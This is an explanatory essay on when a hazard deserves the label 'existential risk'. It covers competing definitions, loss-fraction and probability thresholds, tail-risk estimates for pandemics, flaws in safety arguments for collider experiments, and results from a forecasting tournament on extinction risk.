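# When to call a hazard an existential risk: probability, predictability, preventability and the wear on the word

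## What the word "existential" claims about a hazard

An existential risk is the chance of an event that would end humanity or permanently destroy most of the value its future could have had. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the phrase this meaning in 2002, and a small research field has since formed to study such risks. Its usual subjects are nuclear war, engineered pathogens, asteroids, climate change and advanced artificial intelligence.

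People disagree about which of these hazards should be called existential. Some hold that a hazard we can foresee, and could prevent if we tried, may be an enormous problem that we should get on with solving, but doesn't threaten our existence. This view often comes from a worry that calling everything alarming "existential" will weaken the word. Others answer that the label depends on how bad the worst outcome would be, and that foreseeing an outcome doesn't make it less bad. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about the definition. The definition has to come first, because none of the standard ones mentions foresight or prevention.

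### Hazard, risk and catastrophe

An asteroid is a hazard, a source of possible harm. If it hits and nobody survives, that event is the catastrophe, and the risk is the chance of that event. An asteroid can therefore pose an existential risk for millions of years without causing a catastrophe. Calling the asteroid itself an existential risk is common shorthand.

The shorthand is mostly harmless, but even specialists make mistakes with it. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, Convergence Analysis' guide to the vocabulary, gives an example from Millett and Snyder-Beattie's work on the cost-effectiveness of biosecurity. In one model, they assumed that each pandemic of a certain kind had a one in ten thousand chance "of causing an existential risk". Taken literally, that means 9,999 such pandemics in ten thousand would carry no risk at all of ending humanity, which is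 hard to believe of any global pandemic. They presumably meant that one in ten thousand would end humanity.

Extinction risk is only one part of existential risk. In *Democratising Risk*, a critique from within the field, Cremer and Kemp (2021) complain that journalists keep misreporting the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe as a 1 in 6 chance of extinction. Ord's figure also includes an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and an inescapable dystopia. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) are more careful in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, treating extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment as separate endpoints because avoiding one does not mean avoiding the others.

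Global catastrophic risk is a broader and looser term than existential risk. Bostrom and his co-editor Milan Ćirković used it for risks that might do "serious damage to human well-being on a global scale", and other writers set a threshold, such as the death of a tenth of the world's population. Most definitions include the Black Death. Every existential catastrophe is also a global catastrophe, but humanity could recover from most global catastrophes.

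Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, classified risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity ("endurable" or "terminal"). An existential risk is both global and terminal. A stolen car is personal and endurable, while a fatal crash is personal and terminal. A recession in one country is local and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. Bostrom classed even a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade as endurable, because humanity could eventually recover from either. Terminal risks include some that don't kill, such as a life sentence in prison.

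The classic argument for why the prospect of recovery matters so much is a thought experiment by Derek Parfit, which Bostrom (2013) quotes at length in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, though he believed most people wouldSay the opposite. Civilisation is a few thousand years old and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion, but only the war that kills everyone is certain to rule out any future civilisation. Someone who rejects Parfit's ranking will see much less need for a special word.

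An existential risk also differs from what Ord calls an "existential risk factor", which raises the chance of an existential catastrophe without itself being one. War between great powers is a standard example. Epidemiologists treat smoking in much the same way. Smoking is not a disease, but they can ask how much disease would go away if nobody smoked. Cremer and Kemp find the division between direct risks and mere factors too neat, since nobody understands societies or the Earth system well enough to say which disasters could cause an existential catastrophe and which could only contribute to one. That is a fair objection to sorting real cases this way, but the two terms still mean different things.

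### From extinction to expected value

The simplest definition of an existential catastrophe covers only extinction. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, start with an event that "causes the end of existence of our descendants". They like this definition because it marks a natural boundary and everybody understands it. Greaves (2023), in her survey *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that humanity will die out eventually whatever happens, if only because the universe will run down, so the definition should specify premature extinction. She also thinks it shouldn't refer to the "human species", because if our descendants evolve into what biologists would classify as a new species, that need not be a loss. Her best version of the extinction-only definition is the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life.

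Cotton-Barratt and Ord then describe a case that this definition gets wrong. A totalitarian regime takes over the Earth and uses mass surveillance to make rebellion impossible. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano throws up enough ash to stop agriculture for decades and everyone starves. Under the extinction-only definition, the eruption is the existential catastrophe. But most of the damage happened thousands of years earlier, when the regime entrenched itself, because from then on something was bound to kill everyone eventually. We would like to say that the takeover was the existential catastrophe.

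Bostrom's definitions allow this. In 2002, Bostrom called a risk existential if the bad outcome would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or would "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half covers the regime. In the 2013 paper, Bostrom instead required that the risk threaten the premature extinction of that life or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The new wording adds "premature", for the reason Greaves gives, and "desirable", which has since caused much argument.

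The same paper sorts existential catastrophes into four classes based on technological maturity, which Bostrom defines as a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible. In *human extinction*, humanity dies out before reaching maturity. In *permanent stagnation*, humanity survives but never reaches it, perhaps because civilisation collapses for good. In a *flawed realization*, humanity reaches maturity but in a way that irreversibly wastes nearly all of the value it could have achieved. In *subsequent ruination*, humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, but later developments ruin them.

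In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) gives the shortest definition of existential risks: "risks that threaten the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". This covers extinction without naming it, since an extinct humanity has no potential left. According to Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?*, Ord says explicitly that he does not mean the word "humanity" to exclude the value of other animals, the environment or whatever succeeds *Homo sapiens*.

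Another case from Cotton-Barratt and Ord shows a problem with "potential". A totalitarian regime takes over the Earth, but there is a slight chance that humanity will escape. If we don't call this an existential catastrophe, we leave out exactly the kind of event that we have every reason to avoid. If we do, and people then escape, we have to admit that the "permanent" loss was not permanent. Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, also questions the word "permanent", since it would exclude a catastrophe that crippled a civilisation for a billion years before it recovered.

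The difficulty, Cotton-Barratt and Ord argue, is that humanity's potential is a matter of degree. They propose to count as an existential catastrophe any event that causes "the loss of a large fraction of expected value". The expected value of the future is the sum of the values of all possible futures, each weighted by its probability. A takeover that leaves a slim chance of escape removes most of that value when it happens, so it counts as an existential catastrophe even if people later get free. They would call the escape an "existential eucatastrophe", their term for an event that greatly increases expected value.

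Greaves settles on something similar, but restores the word "permanent" because of an imaginary case. A powerful sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century, tortures them all, and dies, after which life returns to normal. The loss of value could equal that of extinction, but the future after 2200 is unaffected. Nobody who works on existential risk is worried about such events, so she thinks it reasonable to exclude them from the definition.

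These definitions concern the size of a loss and, in most versions, whether it lasts. None of them mentions predictability or preventability, and the examples published with the first definition confirm that the omission was deliberate. Bostrom's list of sudden extinction scenarios has one entry for "something unforeseen", so somebody had foreseen all the others. The list includes accidents with self-replicating nanotechnology, although he describes several engineering practices that would prevent them, and asteroid impacts, although he thinks we would have a good chance of deflecting an asteroid that we spotted in time. He excludes some foreseen hazards, including supervolcanoes and solar flares, but only because he thought them too unlikely to cause human extinction. Ord goes further and says that the greatest risks "can be addressed by human action". He treats this as a reason to act and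 still calls them existential.

Two refinements that Greaves discusses but does not adopt come closest to being an exception. One would require a predictable causal chain from the event to the loss, and the other would measure potential by what humanity could achieve under the best possible policy.

### How much has to be lost

Nobody can apply "a large fraction" without a number, and the choice of number affects which events qualify. That number, called the loss fraction here, is the share of the future's expected value that an event must remove to count as existential.

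Suppose that a free future is worth 100, extinction is worth 0, and a lasting dictatorship is worth 2, because people would still be alive and some of them would have decent days. To keep the sums simple, suppose also that a free future was assured until the dictators took over. Greaves has a case of this kind, a global dictatorship with about a 1% chance of overthrow. The expected value after the takeover is then

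0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 2 = 2.98.

The future was worth 100 and is now worth 2.98, so the takeover has removed 97% of it. That is an existential catastrophe on anybody's reading. Now let the chance of escape be 30%:

0.30 × 100 + 0.70 × 2 = 31.4.

This takeover has removed 69%, so it was an existential catastrophe if the loss fraction required is 50%, but not if it is 90%.

| Chance of escape | Expected value after the takeover | Share lost | Existential at 50%? | Existential at 90%? |
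|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.98 | 97% | yes | yes |
| 30% | 31.4 | 69% | yes | no |
| 50% | 51 | 49% | no | no |

With these values and a loss fraction of 90%, the dictatorship counts as existential only if the chance of escape is below about 8%. With a loss fraction of 50%, it counts as long as that chance is below about 49%. Two people who agree about every fact and value but use different loss fractions will therefore disagree about whether to call a wide range of very bad regimes existential.

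Greaves suggests setting the threshold at a 90% loss of value, and adds that 50% would also be reasonable. She doesn't consider this vagueness a defect, because the ordinary concept of an existential catastrophe is vague in the same way and a sharper definition would add false precision. Ord leaves his thresholds vague on purpose, but he says that in an existential catastrophe "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains", which sounds nearer to 90% than to 50%. A 30% chance of escape would leave nearly a third of the value, and few people would call a third very little. Convergence Analysis would write "the vast majority" into the definition to make this plain.

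Whether losing the slight hope of escape from the regime is a second existential catastrophe depends on how bad the dictatorship is. Cotton-Barratt and Ord say it is one, since it removes most of the value that remained after humanity entered the regime. But with a 1% chance of escape and a dictatorship worth 2, losing that hope lowers the expected value from 2.98 to 2, a 33% loss that falls short of both cut-offs. The dictatorship would have to be worth less than about 1 for the loss to exceed even 50%.

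The chance of escape is different from the chance that the dictators take over. The loss fraction sets how bad the event must be if it happens, but none of the definitions includes a minimum probability that it will happen.

### The quarrel over "value" and "potential"

The values 100, 2 and 0 in the example were made up. In real cases, someone has to assign the values, and critics of the broad definitions ask who would do it.

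Torres argues that no fact could settle what "potential" means. A transhumanist, who wants people to outgrow their biological limits, will measure it by technology and growth. An anarcho-primitivist may think that life reaches its full potential when we go back to hunting and gathering. Each would see the other's ideal future as close to a catastrophe.

Cremer and Kemp argue that the field's leading definitions grew out of what they call the techno-utopian approach, a mixture of transhumanism, total utilitarianism (the view that we should maximise the sum of well-being) and a strong priority for the far future. Few people hold that combination. Its effect shows in Bostrom's four classes, where a world in which people live sustainably and fairly for the next billion years, but without major technological progress, counts as permanent stagnation. That makes it an existential catastrophe, like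 extinction in a nuclear war, which would startle many people. Ord's more abstract wording avoids saying this outright, but Cremer and Kemp trust it less for that reason, because a value hidden inside "potential" is harder for readers to reject and may go unnoticed even by the author. In the book version, *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) conclude that any definition in terms of lost value ties the field to the values of a particular group.

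Bostrom had already conceded part of this. In his scheme, extinction and stagnation are descriptive categories, but calling a mature civilisation "flawed" is a value judgement, so he says existential risk is "in part an evaluative notion". He argues that we don't need to agree on the ideal future to protect it. In his view, if we are deeply unsure what is worth wanting, we have reason to keep our options open and leave the question to wiser successors. Ord similarly proposes that humanity first make itself safe, then hold a "Long Reflection" on what its potential is.

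Cremer and Kemp reply that this puts things in the wrong order. We must know what we are safe from before we can know that we are safe, and we must judge futures before we can classify some of them as dystopias. Whether slowing technology down or speeding it up looks like a threat depends on one's idea of our potential. So there is no neutral way to keep every option open, because some options close others.

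We could try to keep value judgments out of the definition by counting only extinction, but Torres shows that this has problems of its own. If *Homo sapiens* evolves over millions of years into a wiser and kinder species, then on a strict reading our species has gone extinct, and a development that most people would welcome counts as the worst thing that could happen. Greaves's wording avoids this by replacing our species with "Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life", but it fails in another of Torres's cases, in which superintelligent digital minds copied from one religious extremist kill every human being and go on to flourish in space. If those minds are sentient, Greaves's wording doesn't count this as an existential catastrophe, because intelligent, sentient life has survived. Torres suggests counting the loss of any population, present or future, "that we care about", which classifies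 both cases correctly by bringing values back into the definition.

The larger problem with limiting the term to extinction is that it excludes other outcomes that could be about as bad. Greaves lists three: a nuclear war or pandemic after which a much smaller humanity lives at subsistence level and never recovers; a permanent totalitarian regime under which most future people live badly; and extreme climate change that permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support, without making extinction more likely. Extinction is easy to describe, but people also disagree about whether it is bad. Some theories of population ethics leave unclear whether it is bad that future people never exist, and a few writers think other species would be better off without us. Even someone indifferent to extinction has a use for a term that covers permanent worldwide tyranny.

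So neither side has a definition that both avoids contested values and covers everything that matters. In practice, they disagree less than the argument suggests. Cremer and Kemp accept that nearly everyone can agree to avoid extinction, and that almost no one would choose to live in a nuclear winter. Few people would defend Bostrom's example of a plainly flawed future, in which a small population lives miserably in a wrecked ecosystem. The two sides mainly disagree about futures like the sustainable billion years without new technology. Someone who calls what leads to such a future an existential risk is making a claim about what human life is for.

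### The everyday sense

Most people who see the word "existential" haven't read these definitions. In ordinary English, an existential threat is a threat to the existence of something, which can be almost anything. A cash shortage can be existential for a firm, or an invasion for a state. On Bostrom's grid, most of these threats would be local and terminal, one row away from the cell marked X.

The two senses differ in whose existence is at stake and in whether existence has to be at stake at all. A permanent world dictatorship is an existential catastrophe in the technical sense even though humanity survives. Greaves has some sympathy with people who object to the term because the broad concept covers cases that are not obviously about the existence of anything. She says one could reply that a flourishing future for humanity ceases to exist in these cases, but she keeps the word mainly because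 the literature already uses it. Some researchers have stayed closer to ordinary usage. Torres quotes the website of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which at the time defined an existential risk as one that threatens "the existence of our entire species".

A speaker can therefore say something true in one sense that listeners take in the other. A minister who calls a war existential may mean that the country could cease to exist, while a listener who knows the research literature may think the minister means that humanity could. The everyday sense supports the objection about foresight no more than the technical one does. In everyday use, a firm that will run out of money in March faces an existential threat even if its directors have known since the summer and could still raise the cash.

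## How likely the worst outcome must be

Read literally, the standard definitions cover almost every hazard, because they set no minimum probability. Every global pandemic would pose an existential risk, since each has some chance, "however small", of causing extinction (Beard and colleagues, quoted by Convergence Analysis). So would every particle collider that could conceivably go wrong. In practice, people who call a hazard existential usually mean that the worst outcome is likely enough to worry about, but they seldom say how likely that is.

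### Four possible rules

The simplest rule is to take the term literally and call a hazard existential if it has any chance above zero of ending humanity. This requires no estimate, but it excludes a hazard only if we can be completely certain that it won't end humanity. Some entrants in a large forecasting tournament, discussed below, put the chance of human extinction at exactly zero. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of their answers, leaves those zeros out of its averages because nobody can be infinitely confident that humanity will survive. Under this rule, nearly every hazard counts as existential, so the word no longer helps people decide which ones to worry about.

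A fixed threshold would require a minimum probability over a stated period, such as 1 in 10,000 per century. Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the wartime atomic bomb project, seems to have had a rule like this. According to an interview published in 1959, he would not have gone ahead with the bomb tests if the chance of a global catastrophe, such as igniting the atmosphere, had been more than three in a million. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, doubts that any meaningful calculation could have produced that figure, and the physicist Hans Bethe suspected that Compton had made it up. A fixed threshold keeps out far-fetched stories, but somebody has to pick the number, and the definitions give no reason to prefer 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million.

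Kent himself looks at expected loss, which is the probability of a disaster multiplied by the size of the loss. He was writing about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven, near New York. Some people feared that it might produce a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would set off a runaway reaction and consume the Earth. One group of physicists, Dar and colleagues, argued from the observed rate of supernovae that ten years of experiments had less than a 2 in 100 million chance of doing this, and they considered that safe. About 6 billion people were alive at the time, so a risk of that size means

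2 × 10⁻⁸ × 6 × 10⁹ = 120 expected deaths.

Kent thought it clear that the collider would never have got political approval if it were certain to kill 120 people. Risk analysts normally assume that people are averse to risk, and that losing N lives is at least N times as bad as losing one. On those assumptions, a 2 in 100 million chance of killing everybody is at least as bad as killing 120 people for certain. The chance would have to be about 1.6 in 10 billion to bring the expected toll down to one death. The head of a safety panel at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population, but it is hard to see how else one should use it.

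Existing safety policy implies a much stricter limit. Under British rules on nuclear waste, a chance above one in a million per year of killing around five people was unacceptable. Kent calculates that applying the same standard to the world's population gives a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ per year. If we also count the 10¹⁷ people who might live over the next billion years, the limit falls to 10⁻²².

Kent was asking which risks a laboratory may impose on everybody else, not which hazards to call existential. He also stressed that the physicists had calculated upper bounds, and that the true risk may well be zero. We can still use his method for the label if we keep the severity requirement. Otherwise an industrial accident that was certain to kill 120 people would rank equally with the collider. Even with that requirement, a threshold of one expected death would include any hazard with more than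 a 1 in 8 billion chance of killing everybody alive today, which would exclude very few of the hazards people have studied.

The remaining option is to rank hazards and reserve the word for those that make up a large share of the total risk. Some people at CERN and Brookhaven discussed a relative standard, the "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the risk from asteroids. An asteroid 10 km across hits the Earth about once in 100 million years. Allowing for some chance that humanity would survive, Kent puts the resulting extinction risk at between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100 million per year. He doesn't find the test persuasive, because one risk doesn't justify adding another that we could easily avoid. Few people would accept an industry that killed 10,000 people a year on the grounds that far more die of natural causes.

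Ranking works better for deciding where to spend money than for deciding what to call existential, because a hazard's share of the total risk depends on all the other hazards. Ord estimates that nuclear war has about a 0.1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe over a century, out of a total risk of 1 in 6, so its share is 0.6%. The tournament's superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts, gave nuclear war a 0.074% chance of causing extinction by 2100, out of a total of 1%, so its share is 7.4%. These figures measure slightly different things, but if we required a share of 5%, the superforecasters would call nuclear war existential and Ord would not, although Ord's probability is higher.

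The table shows how the four rules classify some of these cases. It uses illustrative thresholds and treats the collider's risk as equal to its upper bound.

| Case | Any chance | 1 in 10,000 per century | One expected death | 5% of total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collider, 2 in 100 million per ten-year run | yes | no | yes | no |
| 10 km asteroid, 1 in 100 million per year | yes | no | yes | no |
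| Nuclear war, superforecasters' estimate | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Nuclear war, Ord's estimate | yes | yes | yes | no |

A fixed probability threshold seems the best of the four options for deciding whether to call a hazard an existential risk. It excludes some hazards, and whether one hazard qualifies doesn't depend on how frightening the others are. But it requires us to estimate the probability of something that has never happened, and to say over what period.

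### Why the period matters

If the risk is 0.1% every year, it comes to 9.5% per century, because humanity's chance of getting through a hundred years is 0.999^100, or about 0.905. Over a thousand years, the risk is 63%. Ord's 1 in 6 per century is equivalent to about 0.18% per year. People may disagree about whether to call a hazard existential simply because some heard "0.1%" and others heard "9.5%" for the same estimate.

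Dar and colleagues made a mistake of this kind. Their bound of 2 in 100 million was for ten years of experiments, and they inferred that it would be safe to run the collider for 500 million years, or 50 million runs of ten years each. As Kent points out, the bound is consistent with a high probability of destroying the Earth during that time. If each run carried the maximum risk the bound allows, the chance of disaster would be about 63%.

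Converting between periods in this way assumes a constant risk. *High risk, low reward*, a philosophical paper on the value of reducing existential risk, starts with such a model. At a constant risk of 20% per century, humanity can expect only four more centuries, while at 0.1% it can expect nearly a thousand. The paper contrasts this with the "time of perils" hypothesis, on which risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if we survive the next few centuries. If that hypothesis is right, an estimate for this century can't simply be extended to later ones. A one-off hazard, such as a particular experiment, has no annual rate, so it makes more sense to give the probability for the whole experiment.

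### Estimating from the tail

There are no past human extinctions to count, but people can estimate the likelihood of one by counting smaller disasters and extrapolating. The estimate depends on the tail of the distribution, which contains the rare, most extreme outcomes, and small differences in the tail's shape change the estimate enormously.

Suppose that there is a 1% chance of an event that kills more than 10 million people. Suppose also that the tail follows a power law, which means that the chance of exceeding a given death toll falls by a constant factor each time the toll is multiplied by ten. The exponent, α, sets how fast it falls:

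P(more than x deaths) = 0.01 × (10 million / x)^α.

With an exponent of 1, an event ten times as deadly is ten times as rare, and with an exponent of 2 it is a hundred times as rare. Suppose the chance of a disaster killing more than 10 million people is 1%. The world's population of 8 billion is 800 times as large, so with an exponent of 1, the chance of passing 8 billion deaths is 1% divided by 800, or 1 in 80,000. With an exponent of 2, it is 1% divided by 800 squared, or 1 in 64 million. Two people who agree on the chance of a disaster that kills 10 million could therefore differ by a factor of 800 on the chance of one that kills everybody.

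Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, estimated the exponent for pandemics. They collected 72 epidemics since 429 BC that had each killed more than 1,000 people, and fitted the tail to those that had killed more than about 200,000. Their result is equivalent to an exponent of about 0.6, which means an extremely fat tail. In the example above, that exponent would make the chance of passing 8 billion deaths about 1 in 6,000. The estimate is imprecise because it rests on about 25 epidemics. Moving the exponent by one standard error in either direction changes the chance to about 1 in 2,300 or 1 in 44,000.

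An exponent below 1 also implies that the average death toll is infinite. However many epidemics we record, a sufficiently enormous one always remains likely enough to swamp the average. That can't be true of a real disease, because a disease can't kill more people than there are, as Cirillo and Taleb point out themselves. A tail that stops at the world's population and a tail that goes on forever look the same in any data we are likely to have, since the deadliest event on record killed something like 150 million people. The two tails differ only near the population limit, which is where an extrapolation to extinction has to reach.

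To deal with this, Cirillo and Taleb stretch the scale so that the limit, H, moves off to infinity. A toll of y deaths becomes

L − H × log((H − y) / (H − L)),

where L is the smallest toll that counts. Tolls far below H barely change, while those close to it become huge. They fit the power law to the stretched numbers and then convert back. The average toll above 200,000 deaths comes out at 20.1 million, compared with 13.9 million if one just averages the historical epidemics. So the record probably understates the danger, but the average is no longer infinite.

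In the example with an exponent of 1, the original calculation gave a 1 in 80,000 chance of more than 8 billion deaths. After the same adjustment to the scale, the chance that fewer than 5,000 people survive is about 1 in 1.1 million. Neither number deserves much confidence. The adjustment accounts for the limit on deaths, but it contains no information about how a pathogen would behave as its victims ran out, or whether it would reach people on remote islands. The historical data don't show this either, because no epidemic has come close to killing everybody.

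Pandemics may not follow a power law. Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, reanalysed the same 72 epidemics and found that a log-normal distribution fits them equally well. A log-normal has a finite average, and its tail eventually falls off faster than any power law. Artificial data he generated from a log-normal passed the same tests that Cirillo and Taleb had used to show a fat tail. The power law did as well as the log-normal only for the 21 largest epidemics, those with more than about 350,000 deaths. Its exponent was 0.344 for epidemics above 33,000 deaths and rose with higher cut-offs, as one would expect if the data were log-normal.

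This is only slightly reassuring. If we scale Corral's log-normal to the same 1% chance of passing 10 million deaths, the chance of passing 8 billion is still about 1 in 20,000. The exponent of 0.344 would make it about 1 in 1,000. So reasonable readings of the same dataset fall on both sides of a 1 in 10,000 threshold, even before anyone corrects for population size. Other fields have the same problem, and the economist Martin Weitzman made it central to an argument about climate policy.

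Pandemic deaths have a fat tail, so averages are a poor guide to them, and Cirillo and Taleb are right to object when people compare pandemic deaths with deaths from falling off ladders. One fall doesn't lead to others, so deaths from falls won't suddenly reach a hundred million in a year. But a fat tail shows only that we can't rule out extinction by pointing to the typical pandemic. To say that a pathogen could kill everyone, we would also need to explain how it could do so.

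### The chance that the argument is wrong

Sometimes the evidence is a theoretical argument instead of a historical record. Physicists may calculate, for instance, that an experiment has a one in a billion chance of destroying the world. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that this figure holds only if the physicists' reasoning is sound, and that the chance it isn't may be far greater than one in a billion.

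Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

The first part is the risk if the argument is sound, multiplied by the chance that it is. The second is the risk if the argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance of that. Suppose that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, and that if there is one, the risk of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000. The sum is

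10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁷,

or about 1 in 10 million. That is a hundred times the physicists' figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that they made a mistake. Ord and colleagues use 1 in 1,000 for both unknowns in their own example, which gives just over 1 in a million.

An estimate of 1 in 1,000 for the chance of a serious flaw in a risk assessment is probably too optimistic. According to a study that Ord and colleagues cite, journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers never get retracted. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong around 1 or 2% of the time, even though a patient's life may depend on it. People who calculate the risk of destroying the world are presumably more careful, but it would be surprising if they were thousands of times more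 careful. Even if their arithmetic is correct, their model may leave something out or the theory behind it may be false. Ord and colleagues suggest estimating the reliability of the theory, the model and the calculations separately.

Ord and colleagues agree that, in general, a flaw in an argument could just as easily mean that the risk is lower as that it is higher. But an estimate of one in a billion leaves hardly any room for the risk to be lower and a great deal of room for it to be higher. For the same reason, allowing for errors in the argument matters only when the estimate is very small. If the estimate is 10%, the correction might change it to 10.001%, a negligible difference.

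Any argument that something is safe might be flawed. A second, independent argument can't remove this doubt, but it reduces it, because both arguments would have to be wrong for the safety case to fail. Finding an independent argument is harder than it sounds. Kent notes that the theoretical case for the collider's safety and the astronomical evidence were not independent, because the astronomical calculations relied on some of the same theory.

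If our only argument that a hazard is safe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, we can't meet Kent's limit of 10⁻¹⁵ per year unless the risk would be below one in a trillion per year even if the argument were wrong. It is hard to imagine having good grounds for that much confidence. So a threshold anywhere near 10⁻¹⁵ would work much like the rule that any chance above zero is enough, since a hazard would count as existential because nobody could prove otherwise.

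However, the formula doesn't show that improbable catastrophes are likely. It requires an estimate of the risk if the argument is flawed, and this estimate is usually a guess. Most mistakes in a paper about black holes, for example, would not mean that one is likely to form.

### What forecasters think

Where there is neither a usable record nor a decisive argument, we can only ask people for their estimates. The most ambitious attempt so far is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes how the organisers recruited 169 people, both superforecasters and experts on nuclear weapons, biological risks, AI and related subjects. Participants gave probabilities, discussed their reasons, and earned bonuses for persuading others. The tournament defined a catastrophe as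 the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people remaining.

| Median forecast by 2100 | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 20% | 6% |
| Superforecasters | 9% | 1% |

Experts and superforecasters differed most on AI. Their estimates were closest, in percentage points, on nuclear war, but even there the experts' median probability of extinction was 0.55%, more than seven times the superforecasters' 0.074%. With a threshold of 1 in 1,000, nuclear war would count as an existential risk by the experts' median but not by the superforecasters'.

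Comparing these results with Ord's takes some care, because his 1 in 6 also covers outcomes other than extinction. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* treats it as a chance of extinction, the mistake that Cremer and Kemp complain of, and concludes that it is 16 times the superforecasters' figure. The real disagreement is probably smaller, though few people would expect those other outcomes to explain the whole gap.

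Four months of discussion changed very few minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say in the forecasting-journal version, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, that this would be puzzling if the participants had been weighing evidence methodically, but less so if they were looking to confirm what they already thought, on questions where nobody would prove them wrong for decades. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. Several participants blamed the format, writing in response to the Institute's announcement that the work was exhausting and that anonymous comment threads were a poor way to change anyone's mind.

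We also shouldn't read 6% as the view of nuclear, biological and AI specialists in general. About 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which takes existential risk unusually seriously. Around half of the experts dropped out.

A more basic worry is whether people can express such small probabilities at all. In a companion survey, 912 college graduates put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 5% when they answered in percentages. When the researchers gave them examples of unlikely events and asked for odds as "1 in so many", their answers were about a million times smaller. An employee of the Institute thought the effect would be weaker among the tournament's participants, who are more used to probabilities. Even a much weaker effect, though, could move an estimate across any threshold we have considered.

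*What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Institute's later check of the short-range forecasts, covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that now have answers. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and neither group beat a simple extrapolation of existing trends. Both groups underestimated progress in AI. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, while experts had given 8.6%. Both groups also overestimated progress in green technology, expecting cheaper hydrogen and much more carbon capture than the world had by 2024.

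The Institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the short-range questions and their views on any of the long-run risks, so accuracy on those questions doesn't show whose estimates of existential risk to trust. The experts underestimated AI progress by less than the other forecasters did, but this doesn't settle the question either, because someone can expect faster progress without expecting extinction. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a 2026 survey by the Institute, reports a separate panel's views on AI's future capabilities and its overall effect on society. It updates some of the AI forecasts but does not repeat the tournament.

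These forecasts are still better than nothing. The group's median was considerably more accurate than the typical individual on the short-range questions, which is a reason to use medians over any one person's number. The forecasts can support a claim such as "informed people put this somewhere between 0.1% and several percent", but they aren't precise enough for a threshold that requires us to distinguish 0.07% from 0.1%.

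### How low the bar should be

Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it. For the gravest dangers, the burden of proof therefore belongs on those who would dismiss the risk, even when estimates are this rough. An emergency room sends for the cardiologist on slight evidence of a heart attack, because a false alarm does much less harm than a missed case. Criminal courts, by contrast, require strong evidence to convict, because convicting an innocent person is so bad. If a mistake could kill 8 billion people, dismissing the risk requires very strong evidence.

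Price objects to a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and attend to the harms that AI does today. He argues that the editors couldn't possibly have had enough evidence to be so dismissive, given what was at stake and how many leading researchers disagreed, though he doesn't claim they were wrong about AI. He compares this with the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. NASA's managers said they aimed for a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers thought the true rate was nearer 1 in 100.

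For AI, Price suggests commercial aviation as a better standard. There are about 100,000 flights a day and roughly three serious accidents a year, or around one accident per 10 million flights. He offers this rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species. But the rate is per flight, and it isn't obvious what the equivalent of a flight would be for AI. A 1 in 10 million risk for every new AI system is quite different from a 1 in 10 million risk for the whole technology.

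One worry is that a bar this low would justify anything. In the extreme version, which philosophers call "Pascal's mugging", a stranger asks for your wallet and says that otherwise he will use magic powers to kill an astronomical number of people. You don't believe him, but however small a probability you assign to the threat, he can name a number of victims large enough to make handing over the wallet seem worthwhile. The same reasoning can be applied to existential risk. If 10¹⁷ future lives are at stake, a one in 10¹⁷ chance of losing them amounts to one expected death, and almost any activity might carry a chance that small. One of *Challenger*'s managers made a similar complaint when he asked the engineers whether they wanted him to wait until April to launch.

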